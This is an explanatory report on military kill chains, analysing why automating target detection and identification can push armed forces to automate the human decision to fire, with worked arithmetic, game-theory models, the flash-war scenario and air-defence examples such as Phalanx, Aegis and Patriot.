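# How automating one step of an attack creates pressure to automate the others

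## The steps of an attack and the people in them

A kill chain is the sequence of steps by which an armed force finds a target, attacks it and checks the result. American doctrine has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The list grew out of an October 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, who predicted that early in the 21st century a military would be able to "find, fix or track, and target" any moving object in the world. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the line became an unofficial slogan of the service, which later added "engage" and "assess". All six steps are now in the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, in a chapter on dynamic targeting, which means attacking targets that were not in that day's plan.

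Suppose a small drone is watching a road, with a headquarters some kilometres behind it and a battery of guns within range.

In the find step, an analyst watching the drone's video notices a vehicle parked under trees, which is only a possible target. In the fix step, the analyst looks closer, decides that it is an enemy armoured vehicle and not a farmer's truck, and works out its position precisely enough for a shell to hit it. In the track step, the drone's pilot keeps the camera on the vehicle. If it slips out of view, the analyst has to repeat the fix step and may have to repeat the find step too.

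The target step is mostly office work. Staff at the headquarters check the vehicle against the no-strike list, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when a force may fire). They estimate the harm to anyone nearby, choose a suitable weapon, and get approval from an officer with the authority to give it. In the engage step, the headquarters sends the order, and the gun crew confirms that it has understood and fires. Afterwards someone looks at the drone's video to assess whether the shells hit and whether to fire again.

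The US Air Force notes that the target step can be the longest of the six, because it has the most requirements to satisfy. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) recounts a strike in Baghdad on 7 April 2003, when someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a neighbourhood at about 2 p.m. A B-1 bomber changed course to attack at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. there was a crater. An attack on a head of state is hardly typical, but in this case roughly 48 minutes passed before the bomber turned, while the flight and the bombing took at most 12.

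The bottleneck is the step that limits how fast, or how often, a force can complete the whole chain. Which step that is depends on how the force is organised as well as on its equipment. Staff can work on several of the six steps at once, although the steps are listed in order. An armed aircraft that detects a target by itself may complete the find and fix steps almost together, and its crew may then go through the target and engage steps without a long round of approvals.

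### Automation belongs to a step

The drone in the example is uncrewed only in the sense that nobody is aboard. One person flies it, another judges its pictures, and a gun crew fires. A warship has a crew aboard but may carry a gun that, once a sailor has switched it to automatic, detects an incoming missile, aims and shoots by itself. Whether a craft has people aboard therefore doesn't determine whether a person or a machine does the firing.

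Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, define autonomy as the ability of a machine to perform a task without human input. They consider it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. They argue that the word combines three separate matters: how the machine relates to its human controller, how complex the machine is, and which task it performs. A land mine and a toaster are both simple switches that need no one once they are set, and only the task makes the mine a weapon. Their think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), made the same point to diplomats that spring. CNAS (2015) suggested asking, for each task, whether a person does it, a machine does it under supervision, or a machine does it and no person can intervene.

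An army could automate the artillery example one step at a time. Image-recognition software might pick the vehicle out of the video, a tracking program might keep the camera on it, and another program might compare the guns by range and ammunition. Even then, an officer would have to approve the shot and a crew would have to fire it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe the person's role when the weapon fires. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, uses them for robotic weapons, and they remain in use. They are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the person does nothing. The last column of the table gives the nearest term in *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons.

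| Position of the person | The person's part | If the person does nothing | Nearest US term |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each engagement | The weapon does not fire | Semi-autonomous weapon system |
| On the loop | Watches, and can stop the weapon | The weapon fires | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system |
| Out of the loop | None; nobody supervises the engagement | The weapon fires | Autonomous weapon system |

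The American terms do not match the phrases exactly. The directive counts a weapon as an autonomous weapon system if it can choose targets and attack them by itself after someone has switched it on, even if an operator supervises it and can stop it. The term therefore covers both the second and the third row, an overlap that Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) had already pointed out in the first version of the directive. This report uses the term in that sense from here on. Such a weapon need not contain any artificial intelligence. As the Turkish news channel Anews explains, the person who switches it on may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

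The first row allows more automation than it seems to. Under the directive, a weapon is still semi-autonomous if it finds, tracks and identifies potential targets, draws the operator's attention to them, ranks the ones the operator has selected and times the shot. It may also have terminal guidance, which is onboard software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to its target without an operator's signal. Only the decision to select the target has to stay with the operator. A force can therefore automate most of the work in a kill chain, keeping a single human decision in the middle, without its weapons counting as autonomous.

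That decision can also become outdated. The directive allows an operator to select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general type, such as every tank of a given model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation that reconnaissance saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A person chose that formation, but it no longer exists, and the definition does not settle how long the choice remains valid or whether the swarm may hunt the tanks one by one.

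The hardware also does not determine whether the operator is in the loop or on it. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", since it can carry out an entire mission by itself. Yet in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said the operator must still decide whether to attack, which would put that person in the loop. If the account is right, one machine can work either way, and moving the human from the first row of the table to the second may require only a change of procedure. Outsiders would struggle to notice the change. A 2021 UN report led some analysts to believe that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked by itself in Libya, but analysts still disagree about whether it did, and its manufacturer disputes the claim.

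### Information, time and the power to refuse

Much of the recent automation is in the earlier steps of an attack rather than in the weapon itself. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to approve. Because the system doesn't fire weapons, a force that uses one can truthfully say that a human is in the loop. But that person may be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

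*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars with the AI Now Institute, illustrates how this might happen through a fictional story. Software links an intercepted text message to a man named Christo and rates his likelihood of belonging to the enemy army at seven out of ten, which is enough for the system to classify him as a member. An analyst must confirm or reject the rating, but the message is in a dialect the analyst cannot read and the duty translator is away. Because the threat counts as imminent, the analyst has only three minutes, and confirms the rating after looking at some of the evidence and skipping the rest. Airwars maintains that the technology in the story is real and that advanced militaries use it today, but a fictional case cannot show how often real analysts fail this way.

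That analyst may have lacked what is usually called meaningful human control. Diplomats and scholars have disputed exactly what the phrase means for years, but a working test is enough for comparing cases. The person must have enough information to judge the attack, enough time to use that information, and real power to refuse.

Each part of the working test has some support in the literature. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, require that operators make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. They also require a properly tested weapon and trained operators. The working test can treat testing and training as part of information, because a person who does not know how a weapon behaves cannot judge what approving its use will do. The philosopher and cognitive scientist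 Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, says that the time available for a decision is critical. She also notes that people are not morally responsible for decisions made under coercion or for outcomes they could not have foreseen. The power to refuse has support even from Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favours lethal autonomous robots. Human Rights Watch quote him as writing that oversight would not be effective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

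Christo's analyst is in the loop, with the formal power to reject the score, but is badly short of information and time. An officer who knows a ship's automatic gun well, and switches it on for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea, is only on the loop but arguably has more control. An account of a case should therefore describe both the person's position relative to the loop and how much control they have.

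The time requirement is the most open to challenge. Devitt proposes that commanders deliberate beforehand. Her model is the advance care directive, in which a patient decides what doctors may do once the patient can no longer choose. In the military version, commanders would study a system in simulation and exercises, slow its fast decisions down until they could follow each one, and then authorise a bounded set of future actions. This would give people time to deliberate without delaying the weapon, but whoever signs the authorisation cannot know what the scene will look like on the day. The scattered tanks show what can change in 20 minutes, and an authorisation might be weeks old. This presumably matters less in open ocean than in a town.

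### The claim and four questions

This report examines the claim that automating one step of a kill chain can give armed forces a reason to automate the others, including the decision to fire, because the steps people still perform can become the bottleneck.

Something close to this has entered American doctrine. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised guide to choosing targets. The guide is unpublished, but reporters read it for Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The guide describes current practice as "human in the loop" and envisions a move towards systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. According to the guide, the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical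 operational decisions. This is compatible with the guide, which presents complete autonomy only as a future possibility.

A force can have a reason to automate more steps without needing to. The US Air Force lists several ways to speed up an attack that don't involve automation. Planners can keep aircraft on call before any target appears, staff can work on steps in parallel, and a commander can delegate the authority to engage to whichever command post has the best information about the situation. A force can also train more analysts or accept the delay, which it can calculate.

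Armed forces also automate for reasons unrelated to any bottleneck. Besides faster response, Human Rights Watch lists needing fewer personnel and lowering the risk to soldiers. If jamming cuts the radio link, a drone's pilot cannot complete the attack however quickly he decides, so his side has a reason to let the drone steer itself.

Four questions put to every case keep these possibilities apart:

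1. Which step did a machine take over first?
2. What became the bottleneck?
3. Did the force automate that step next, and for what reason?
4. What information, time and power to refuse did the person keep?

The reason given in answer to the third question matters most. If a force automated the approval of strikes because approvals were piling up, the case supports the claim. If it did so because of jamming, the order of events may look identical, but the cause is different. Cases in which the force left the slow step to people are equally useful, since they may show what can limit the pressure. Even in those cases, the fourth question needs its own answer, because a force can keep a person in the loop but allow that person only three minutes to decide.

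## Why the human step becomes the slow one

The case for expecting automation to spread along a kill chain has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines can do some of the steps much faster than people can.
2. The steps left to people then take up a larger share of the total time.
3. The side that finishes its kill chain sooner tends to win the engagement.
4. When one side speeds up, its rivals respond by speeding up too.
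5. Both sides therefore shorten the human step or remove it.

Only the human step's larger share of the total time follows from arithmetic. The other premises are claims about machines, battles and governments, and any of them can be wrong in a particular case. The conclusion also covers two very different outcomes, since an officer might stay in the loop but decide in one minute instead of three, or might be removed from the decision entirely.

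### Where the argument comes from

Thomas Adams stated the conclusion in the title of his 2001 article *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, published in the US Army War College's quarterly. The philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the reasoning in *Killer Robots* (2007). He had contacted the manager of Future Combat Systems, a US Army programme that the press called a "robot army", and the manager was quick to insist that a person would approve any decision to use lethal force. Sparrow accepted this for the short to medium term but doubted that it would last. He thought the pressures that lead armed forces to deploy robots also favour letting the robots choose targets and open fire.

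Sparrow gave three reasons why militaries would be pushed to remove human oversight from weapons. Faster missiles and better guidance keep shortening the time a pilot has to react, until it is less than a person needs. The radio link to a human overseer is a weak point that an enemy will attack early. And once one country can deploy weapons that work without oversight, every other country has a powerful incentive to do the same. But his paper argues that such weapons would be unethical, because nobody could justly be held responsible for what they did.

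The argument reached the top of the Pentagon within a decade. On 30 March 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, told an audience in Washington that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how best to compete, according to AFP's *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016). He also promised that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine. Pellerin's *Work* (2016), the Pentagon's own account, records an exception for "things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber or electronic warfare. Work thus accepted the argument about speed, but only in the fields where he thought it held.

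This mechanism is much older than computers. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg described how speeding up one industrial process exposes a shortage in another, which then attracts inventors. In the usual example, from the cotton industry, a device that let weavers work faster left them short of yarn, so inventors mechanised spinning. The machines then spun more yarn than hand weavers could use, so inventors turned to the power loom.

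*Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, traces a similar history in armed forces using the OODA loop, a common military description of decision-making as four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Industrial machinery took over much of the acting, by moving troops and delivering fire from a distance. Digital technology took over much of the observing, and AI is now taking over some of the orienting, which means working out what the observations show. Each change strained the other steps, but armed forces often responded by using more people. Guided weapons allowed smaller forces but required more complex command, and the growth of surveillance brought larger headquarters with better-educated staff. The shortage of weavers led to a new machine, but armed forces have often met a shortage of analysts by adding analysts,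 so a bottleneck alone doesn't explain why they would automate the slow step.

### The arithmetic of a faster kill chain

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from speeding up part of a job. He was concerned with computer programs, but the reasoning applies to any job made of steps done one after another. Let p be the share of the original time taken by the steps that improve, and let s be how many times faster those steps become. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

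S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As the machine improves, p/s shrinks towards zero, but 1 − p stays where it was.

Suppose finding a target takes 10 minutes, identifying it 5, deciding whether to fire 3 and firing 2. A program then does the finding and identifying 30 times faster. Those two steps took 15 of the 20 minutes, so p, the share of the time that was sped up, is 0.75, and S, the speedup of the whole attack, is 1 / (0.25 + 0.025), or about 3.6.

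| Step | Time before | Share before | Time after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 10 min | 50% | 20 s | 6% |
| Identifying | 5 min | 25% | 10 s | 3% |
| Deciding | 3 min | 15% | 3 min | 55% |
| Firing | 2 min | 10% | 2 min | 36% |
| Total | 20 min | 100% | 5.5 min | 100% |

The officer is as quick as before, but the decision now takes up more than half of the attack's total time. Even a program that worked instantly would save only another 30 seconds, so anyone who wants a faster attack has to speed up the decision or the gun.

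Automating the decision saves 3 minutes whether or not the program exists. It cuts the total from 20 minutes to 17 without the program, and from 5.5 to 2.5 with it. If the target stays exposed for 4 minutes, only 2.5 minutes is fast enough, so in this example the second automation is worth having only because of the first.

The 4-minute target is a convenient example, because the benefit of automating the decision depends on how long targets stay exposed. If a target stays put for 18 minutes, automating the decision helps only before the program arrives, since afterwards the force has time to spare. If targets stay exposed for 10 minutes on average and are equally likely to disappear in any given minute, a 20-minute attack catches about 135 out of 1,000. Automating the decision cuts the attack to 17 minutes and raises the catch to about 183. With the program, it raises the catch from about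 577 to 779. Automating the decision therefore catches roughly 50 more targets before the program and 200 more after it, although the proportional gain is about 35% in both cases.

The same figures also weaken the case for removing the officer. An attack on the 4-minute target needs 30 seconds of machine work and 2 minutes of firing, which leaves the officer 90 seconds to decide. The officer gains time when targets stay longer. If a target is exposed for 20 minutes, the time to decide rises from 3 minutes to 17.5. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) makes a similar point about nuclear forces, that well-used automation could give leaders more time in a crisis. The pressure to cut the human step comes mainly from fleeting targets that the force previously could not hit.

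These figures assume that the officer can rely on the program. If the officer re-identifies every target by hand, those 5 minutes return, the attack takes 10.5 minutes and the speed-up falls from 3.6 to 1.9. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that redoing the machine's work defeats much of the purpose of using it, but that there is much less reason to have a human reviewer who doesn't redo it. The piece acknowledges that reviewers do catch real errors in some settings. The 3 minutes in the example are an assumption, and only trials can show how much delay human approval adds, or how much checking gets done in that time.

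Goldfarb and Lindsay also point to work that isn't counted when timing a single strike. In data-heavy warfare, staff struggle to connect systems, negotiate access to data and deal with configuration glitches. A program may save 14.5 minutes on each attack but still need many people to keep it running.

### Four pressures, only one of them about speed

A force may want to reduce the human part of an attack even when no target is about to escape. Suppose a program proposes 100 targets a day, all stationary, and one officer reviews them in an 8-hour shift. The officer has 4.8 minutes for each, which is enough if a review takes 3. At 160 proposals a day the officer has no time to spare, and at 400 the officer has only 72 seconds for each.

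Employing more officers solves the problem of excess volume, since three of them could spend 3.6 minutes on each of the 400 proposals. Extra staff don't relieve a shortage of time on a single target that will vanish in 4 minutes, because the decision still takes 3 minutes however many officers are on duty.

More proposals can nonetheless cause delays before reviews fill the officer's shift. If proposals arrive at random, some arrive while the officer is busy and have to wait. For reviews of fixed length, the long-run average wait is ut / (2(1 − u)), where t is the length of a review and u is the fraction of the shift the officer spends reviewing. With 100 proposals a day, u is 0.625 and the average wait is 2.5 minutes. With 150, the average wait is 22.5 minutes, even though the officer still has half an hour of the shift free.

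Lost communications, such as the jammed radio link mentioned earlier, are a separate problem that quicker decisions cannot solve. Richard Purcell, an independent analyst, writes in The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapons* (2018) that cyber attacks can also cut the link.

Purcell also lists personnel costs, which rose by 46% in the US armed forces between 2000 and 2014, although the size of the force barely changed. A machine needs no housing, medical care or pension. If every drone needs its own trained operator, the number of operators limits how many drones can fly, even in a campaign with no time pressure.

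| Pressure | What runs short | What could relieve it without automating the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes before the target moves or the enemy fires | Weapons kept closer, faster firing, authority delegated to a nearer officer |
| Volume | Officers' hours | More officers, or fewer and better proposals |
| Lost communications | A working link to the person | Links that resist jamming, relay aircraft, calling off the attack |
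| Scarce operators | Trained people | Recruitment, training, simpler controls |

Advocates of automation tend to treat problems of volume and time as one. According to a commentary in Common Dreams (2020), American strategists see machines at senior command levels as essential because sensor information is growing exponentially and war is getting faster. The growth in information is a problem of volume, which a headquarters might reduce by filtering the data or hiring staff, while only the faster fighting is a problem of time.

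### Whether a machine can take over the judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay accept much of the mechanism but reject the usual conclusion. They split a decision into parts, including prediction and judgement. Prediction means using available data to fill in missing information, such as whether the shape under the trees is a tank. Judgement means deciding what matters and how much, including whether the tank is worth the risk to a nearby house. When a good becomes cheaper, demand for its complements rises, as cheaper bread increases demand for butter. AI has similarly made prediction easier, and more predictions call for more judgement. In their later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they conclude that greater military reliance on AI will make the human element in war more important.

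They expect this to vary by task. Where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics and administration, they expect full automation. Where data are plentiful but judgement is difficult, as in much intelligence work and planning, people and machines should work together. Strategy and command, which combine poor data with hard judgements, are better left to people. The dangerous combination is a clear goal with poor data, because a machine will pursue the goal based on bad predictions. Their example is an autonomous weapon that fires on civilians or friendly troops.

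Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument partly supports the bottleneck claim. If every prediction needs an act of judgement, then the officer in the worked example is under more pressure after the program arrives, as the claim predicts. Organisations also try to use less of any input that is valuable and scarce, as judgement is here. The disagreement is about whether they can. Goldfarb and Lindsay allow that they sometimes can. If someone can specify in advance when to take an action, one act of judgement covers many cases and a machine can apply it. "Fire at anything approaching this ship at missile speed" might be such a rule. A rule for firing at vehicles is much harder to write, because a vehicle may be a farmer's truck.

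The economics behind the argument also has a limit. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2017) models a choice between a safe action and a risky one whose payoff depends on the circumstances and takes effort to work out. A later version of the paper states that prediction and judgement are complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult". Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves call judgement in war notoriously difficult. A model of one abstract choice can't settle what armies will do, but that difficulty is a reason to doubt that the condition holds in war.

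James Johnson goes further than Goldfarb and Lindsay. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), he argues that AI can't reliably even complement people in understanding the strategic environment, let alone replace them. His claim is about strategic decisions, which usually take days or weeks, so it is compatible with people using less judgement at the moment of firing. A general may need more judgement than ever to decide whether to attack a city, even though a vehicle crew with a missile seconds away has no time to use any.

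### When speed wins and when waiting costs nothing

The premise that speed wins engagements is strongest in a duel. If two sides have each other in range and the first shot is usually decisive, a small advantage in reaction time can matter a great deal. An article in Big Think calls this the "gunslinger advantage" of AI and predicts that it will lead militaries to automate wherever a split second substantially improves the chance of survival. Sparrow's example is air combat, and Work's exceptions for cyber and electronic warfare follow the same logic.

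For cyber operations, the Cipher Brief article cites figures from the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time from the disclosure of a software flaw to the first observed attack that uses it. That interval fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. At such speeds, a defender whose repairs wait for human review is clearly in trouble. But the tracker measures how quickly attacks come, not whether the attackers still approved them. The article also concedes that the argument is harder to apply to lethal force.

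A human decision need not delay an attack on a target that will still be there tomorrow, such as a bridge, dam, airfield or fuel depot. If a commander plans to destroy a bridge next week, an officer can spend a day on the decision during time that would otherwise be spent waiting, so Amdahl's law doesn't apply. The same can be true of a parked vehicle if a drone can keep watching it. Waiting may even improve the attack if people leave the area or a second source confirms what the vehicle is.

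Even when targets are fleeting, the decision may not be the bottleneck. In the worked example, firing takes 2 minutes, and a battery with enough shells for 20 attacks a day gains nothing from an officer who can approve 160. In a 2017 interview with Joint Force Quarterly, Work said the aim was to speed up effects on the battlefield, not just decisions. He proposed connecting machines through common data standards, which would let the human operator decide sooner by improving the information they receive.

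Winning engagements faster doesn't necessarily win the war, either. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that when a machine solves one problem well, a savvy adversary will change the problem, perhaps by hiding among civilians, feeding the system false data or attacking political support for the war. They think this could make AI-enabled wars longer and less decisive. Herr (2015) points out in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?* that analysts were already predicting in the 1960s that human performance would matter much less in combat, and he considers reports of human obsolescence exaggerated. Those early predictions should lower confidence in sweeping forecasts, but they are weak evidence about the narrow cases in which seconds do count.

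### Rivalry as a game

Sparrow claims that one country's autonomous weapons would give every other country a reason to adopt them too. This claim can be written as a game between two states, each choosing whether to keep or remove the human decision before its weapons fire. In each cell of the table, the first number is the payoff to the state choosing the row, and the second is its rival's. The numbers are invented, and at first only their order matters.

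| | Rival keeps the human decision | Rival removes it |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps the human decision | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| State removes it | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A state that removes the human decision gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival keeps it, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival removes it too. Each state does better by removing the decision whatever the other does, so both end up with 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would have got if both had kept it.

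The result depends on the payoff of 4 for being the only side to automate. Suppose that autonomous weapons sometimes hit friendly troops or start fights nobody wanted, and that these failures reduce that payoff to 2. A state that expects its rival to keep the human decision now prefers to keep its own, but it would still automate if the rival did. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it has two stable outcomes, in which both states keep the human decision or both remove it. With these numbers, a state does better by keeping it if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

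Sparrow's claim is true in both games, since in each a side does better to automate once its rival has. The games differ in whether a side gains by automating first. In an assurance game, a mistaken belief about the rival can be enough to end restraint, so unsupported claims about rivals are dangerous. The Cipher Brief article asserts that America's adversaries are moving towards machine speed faster than the United States is, but its evidence for the trend is mostly about cyber tools, several of them American.

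In August 2016 two senior Pentagon officials disagreed about the military value of keeping people in control. Robert Work believed that people and machines working together would beat machines without oversight. If he was right, there is no dilemma, because keeping a person involved is the better choice even against a fully automated rival. According to a report reposted in *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (Hurst, 2016), Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, feared that Work was too optimistic and that the United States might handicap itself by insisting on human control. Army leaders replied that robots without a person in the loop would shoot civilians. The better choice may well differ between tasks such as air combat and street patrols, in which case a state could face the dilemma in one task but not another.

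The two states may have different incentives to automate. Work reported by the Daily Herald suggested that authoritarian regimes might find autonomous weapons more attractive because such weapons would concentrate the ability to act among a handful of leaders. Such a regime might automate even if it gained no speed and had no rival. Horowitz and colleagues argue that the states most likely to tolerate risky automation are those that fear losing their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. One state determined to automate is enough to put pressure on another that would rather have held back.

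Restraint can last even in a prisoner's dilemma if the game is repeated. Suppose each state keeps the human decision until it sees the other remove it, and then removes its own for good. A state that cheats gets 4 a year instead of 3 until its rival notices, and 1 a year afterwards. Restraint is stable if d to the power k is at least (4 − 3) / (4 − 1), or one third, where d is the value a government places on next year's payoff relative to this year's and k is the number of years before the rival notices. If d is 0.8, restraint holds if the rival would notice within four years and fails if it would take five.

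An agreement to keep people in the loop is harder to sustain than one that limits missile silos, even if both sides would benefit equally. Satellites can count silos, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a weapon still needs human approval. The Center for Public Integrity found that designers of new American weapons were keeping human approval, but that only minor modifications would let the weapons act without it.

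### Flash war

In May 2010 American share prices fell steeply and then recovered most of the loss, all within an hour. A large automated sell order had arrived when traders were already nervous, and high-speed trading programs reacted to the falling prices and to one another. Futures prices stopped falling after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds.

A "flash war" would be the military equivalent. Suppose a drone patrol near a disputed border mistakes a turn by the other side's aircraft for the start of an attack, and fires. The other side's weapons have standing permission to fire back, and they do. Each side now has real evidence that the other is hostile. If each exchange takes 2 seconds and an officer needs 3 minutes to understand what is happening and intervene, 90 exchanges take place before the officer can stop them. The two countries could end up fighting without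 either government having chosen to, even if every weapon followed its instructions.

Horowitz and colleagues argue that the need to fight at machine speed, together with automation bias, could make unintended escalation more likely. They distinguish accidental escalation, where a state does something it did not intend, from inadvertent escalation, where it acts intentionally without knowing that it is crossing the other side's red line. A flash war could involve both kinds of escalation. *Predators or plowshares* argues that uncrewed systems will give nations less time to determine whether an attack is under way and how to respond.

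Armed conflict has natural pauses that a stock exchange lacks, because aircraft have to fly to their targets, launchers run out of missiles, and a border clash becomes a war only if leaders decide to send more forces. Horowitz and colleagues also note that no accidental wars are known, although accidents have raised tensions many times. In other respects war is worse than the market, because no one can undo attacks or pause two hostile armed forces for five seconds, the way an exchange can cancel trades or halt trading for everyone.

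The danger of a flash war also changes the game between rivals. Such a war is most likely when both sides have removed the human decision, so the danger lowers the payoff of that outcome in particular. If the payoff falls from 1 to, say, −5, a state should no longer follow a rival that has automated, because being outpaced is better than an accidental war. But if the rival has kept the human decision, a state still does better by removing its own, for a payoff of 4. The game has become chicken, in which each side does best by automating first and leaving the other to hold back.

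## Air and missile defence, where firing was automated first

Armed forces first let machines fire by themselves in air and missile defence, where a crew may have less than a minute to stop an incoming missile. Three American systems are the usual examples. The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that protects a single ship. Aegis, the combat system of US Navy cruisers and destroyers, connects a ship's radar to its missiles. The Patriot is a mobile missile battery that the army uses against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists all three among weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions.

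### How automation reached the trigger

During the Second World War, American naval gunners followed enemy aircraft by hand. Their Mark 14 gunsight corrected only for how far the aircraft would travel before the shell arrived. Radar could detect aircraft much further away, but in the Battle of Britain staff at headquarters still had to filter and plot the radar reports before fighters could use them. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) traces the weakening of human control to supersonic aircraft and more advanced missiles, which made air defence more complicated and left crews less time to react.

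The problem became acute at sea in 1967, when Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying anti-ship missiles. The US Navy developed the Phalanx gun in the following decade, tested it aboard a destroyer in 1977 and had it in service by 1980. According to a navy fact sheet on GulfLINK, a US military website, the gun automatically searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires, checks whether it has destroyed the target and ceases fire. Separate systems usually perform these functions, but the Phalanx combined the whole kill chain in one machine.

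The gun's two main modes differ in one step, firing. In manual mode, the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and a sailor fires. In automatic mode, the computer also fires, while the sailor supervises and can intervene.

Aegis works at longer range and on a larger scale. Its current radar can reportedly track more than 100 targets at once, and the crew can run the system in automatic mode in certain circumstances. In the 1980s, however, the system could not tell one type of aircraft from another, so people had to make that judgement.

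In a Patriot battery, software sorts the objects the radar detects into classes such as aircraft, ballistic missile or cruise missile. It classifies each object by its flight path, where it came from and whether it is following the rules for friendly traffic. The operators see the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The battery also sends a coded radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer.

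In semi-automatic mode the Patriot's operators decide on each engagement. In automatic mode, once they have set the battery to "ready", it can fire unless they stop it. The descriptions that Bode and Watts collected are not entirely consistent. In one of them, a person still makes the final decision to launch. John Hawley, a psychologist who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s, writes in a 2017 essay for CNAS that the Patriot was one of the first American systems to use "lethal autonomy" in combat.

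The Patriot gained the ability to intercept ballistic missiles in the late 1980s, which required more automation. Hawley considers such engagements too complex and too short for a person to take part in directly. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, likewise said in 2019 that the reaction times involved left "no other answer" than artificial intelligence.

### How many seconds are left for a person

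The shortage of time at sea begins with geometry. A ship's radar cannot see a missile that is still below the horizon. For a radar at height h above a sphere of radius R, Pythagoras' theorem puts the horizon at a distance of about √(2Rh). The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as one third larger than it is. The missile is above the surface too, so its own distance to the horizon has to be added. With the heights in metres, the range in kilometres is

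d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

A ship's radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying 5 metres above the water from up to about 28 km away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile hits the ship 92 seconds later. At 850 metres per second, it takes 33 seconds.

The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose they fire an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres per second, and want it to meet the missile 5 km away to leave some room for a second attempt. The interceptor needs 5 seconds to get there. Detecting the missile, identifying it and preparing to fire takes perhaps 6 seconds, the response time Bode and Watts found reported for several short-range systems in automatic mode.

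| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the horizon to the ship | 92 s | 33 s |
| Time from the horizon to 5 km away | 75 s | 27 s |
| Detection, identification and preparation | −6 s | −6 s |
| Interceptor's flight | −5 s | −5 s |
| Left for a human decision | 64 s | 16 s |

An officer with 64 seconds to decide on a single slow missile could approve a shot and perhaps check something first. The 16 seconds available for a single fast missile are enough to press a button but not to investigate much. If four fast missiles arrive together, the officer has 4 seconds for each. These figures assume that the radar detects the missile as soon as it crosses the horizon. If waves hide a fast missile until it is 12 km away, it reaches the 5 km line in about 8 seconds, and even an instant decision comes too late to stop it there.

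The ship then has to rely on its gun. National Security Journal gives the Phalanx an effective range of 1,486 metres and a rate of fire of 4,500 rounds a minute. A missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses that distance in 5 seconds. One flying at 850 crosses it in under 2, during which the gun can fire about 130 rounds. If an officer waits until the faster missile is in range and then takes 2 seconds to react, there is no time left to fire. Permission is therefore useful only if the officer gives it beforehand, by switching the gun to automatic. This makes interceptions at this range the strongest case for automatic fire. The same outlet considers that the gun proved its worth in Yemen, whose Houthi forces have fired anti-ship missiles at American warships in the Red Sea.

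A fleet can also gain time by putting radar on an aircraft. At 3,000 metres, the same missile comes into view about 235 km away, provided it was launched from at least that far. The fleet then has more than 4 minutes of warning for the fast missile and 13 minutes for the slow one. Airborne radar is expensive and not always present, but where a fleet has it, people may have time to decide whether to fire.

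Air defence supports the bottleneck claim, although the shortage of time came from the enemy's missiles and would have existed without any automation. Automatic firing was useful only because detection and tracking were already automatic. If a crew had needed 60 seconds to plot a missile by hand, automatic firing would have been too late to stop one that arrived in 33.

### The Stark and the Vincennes

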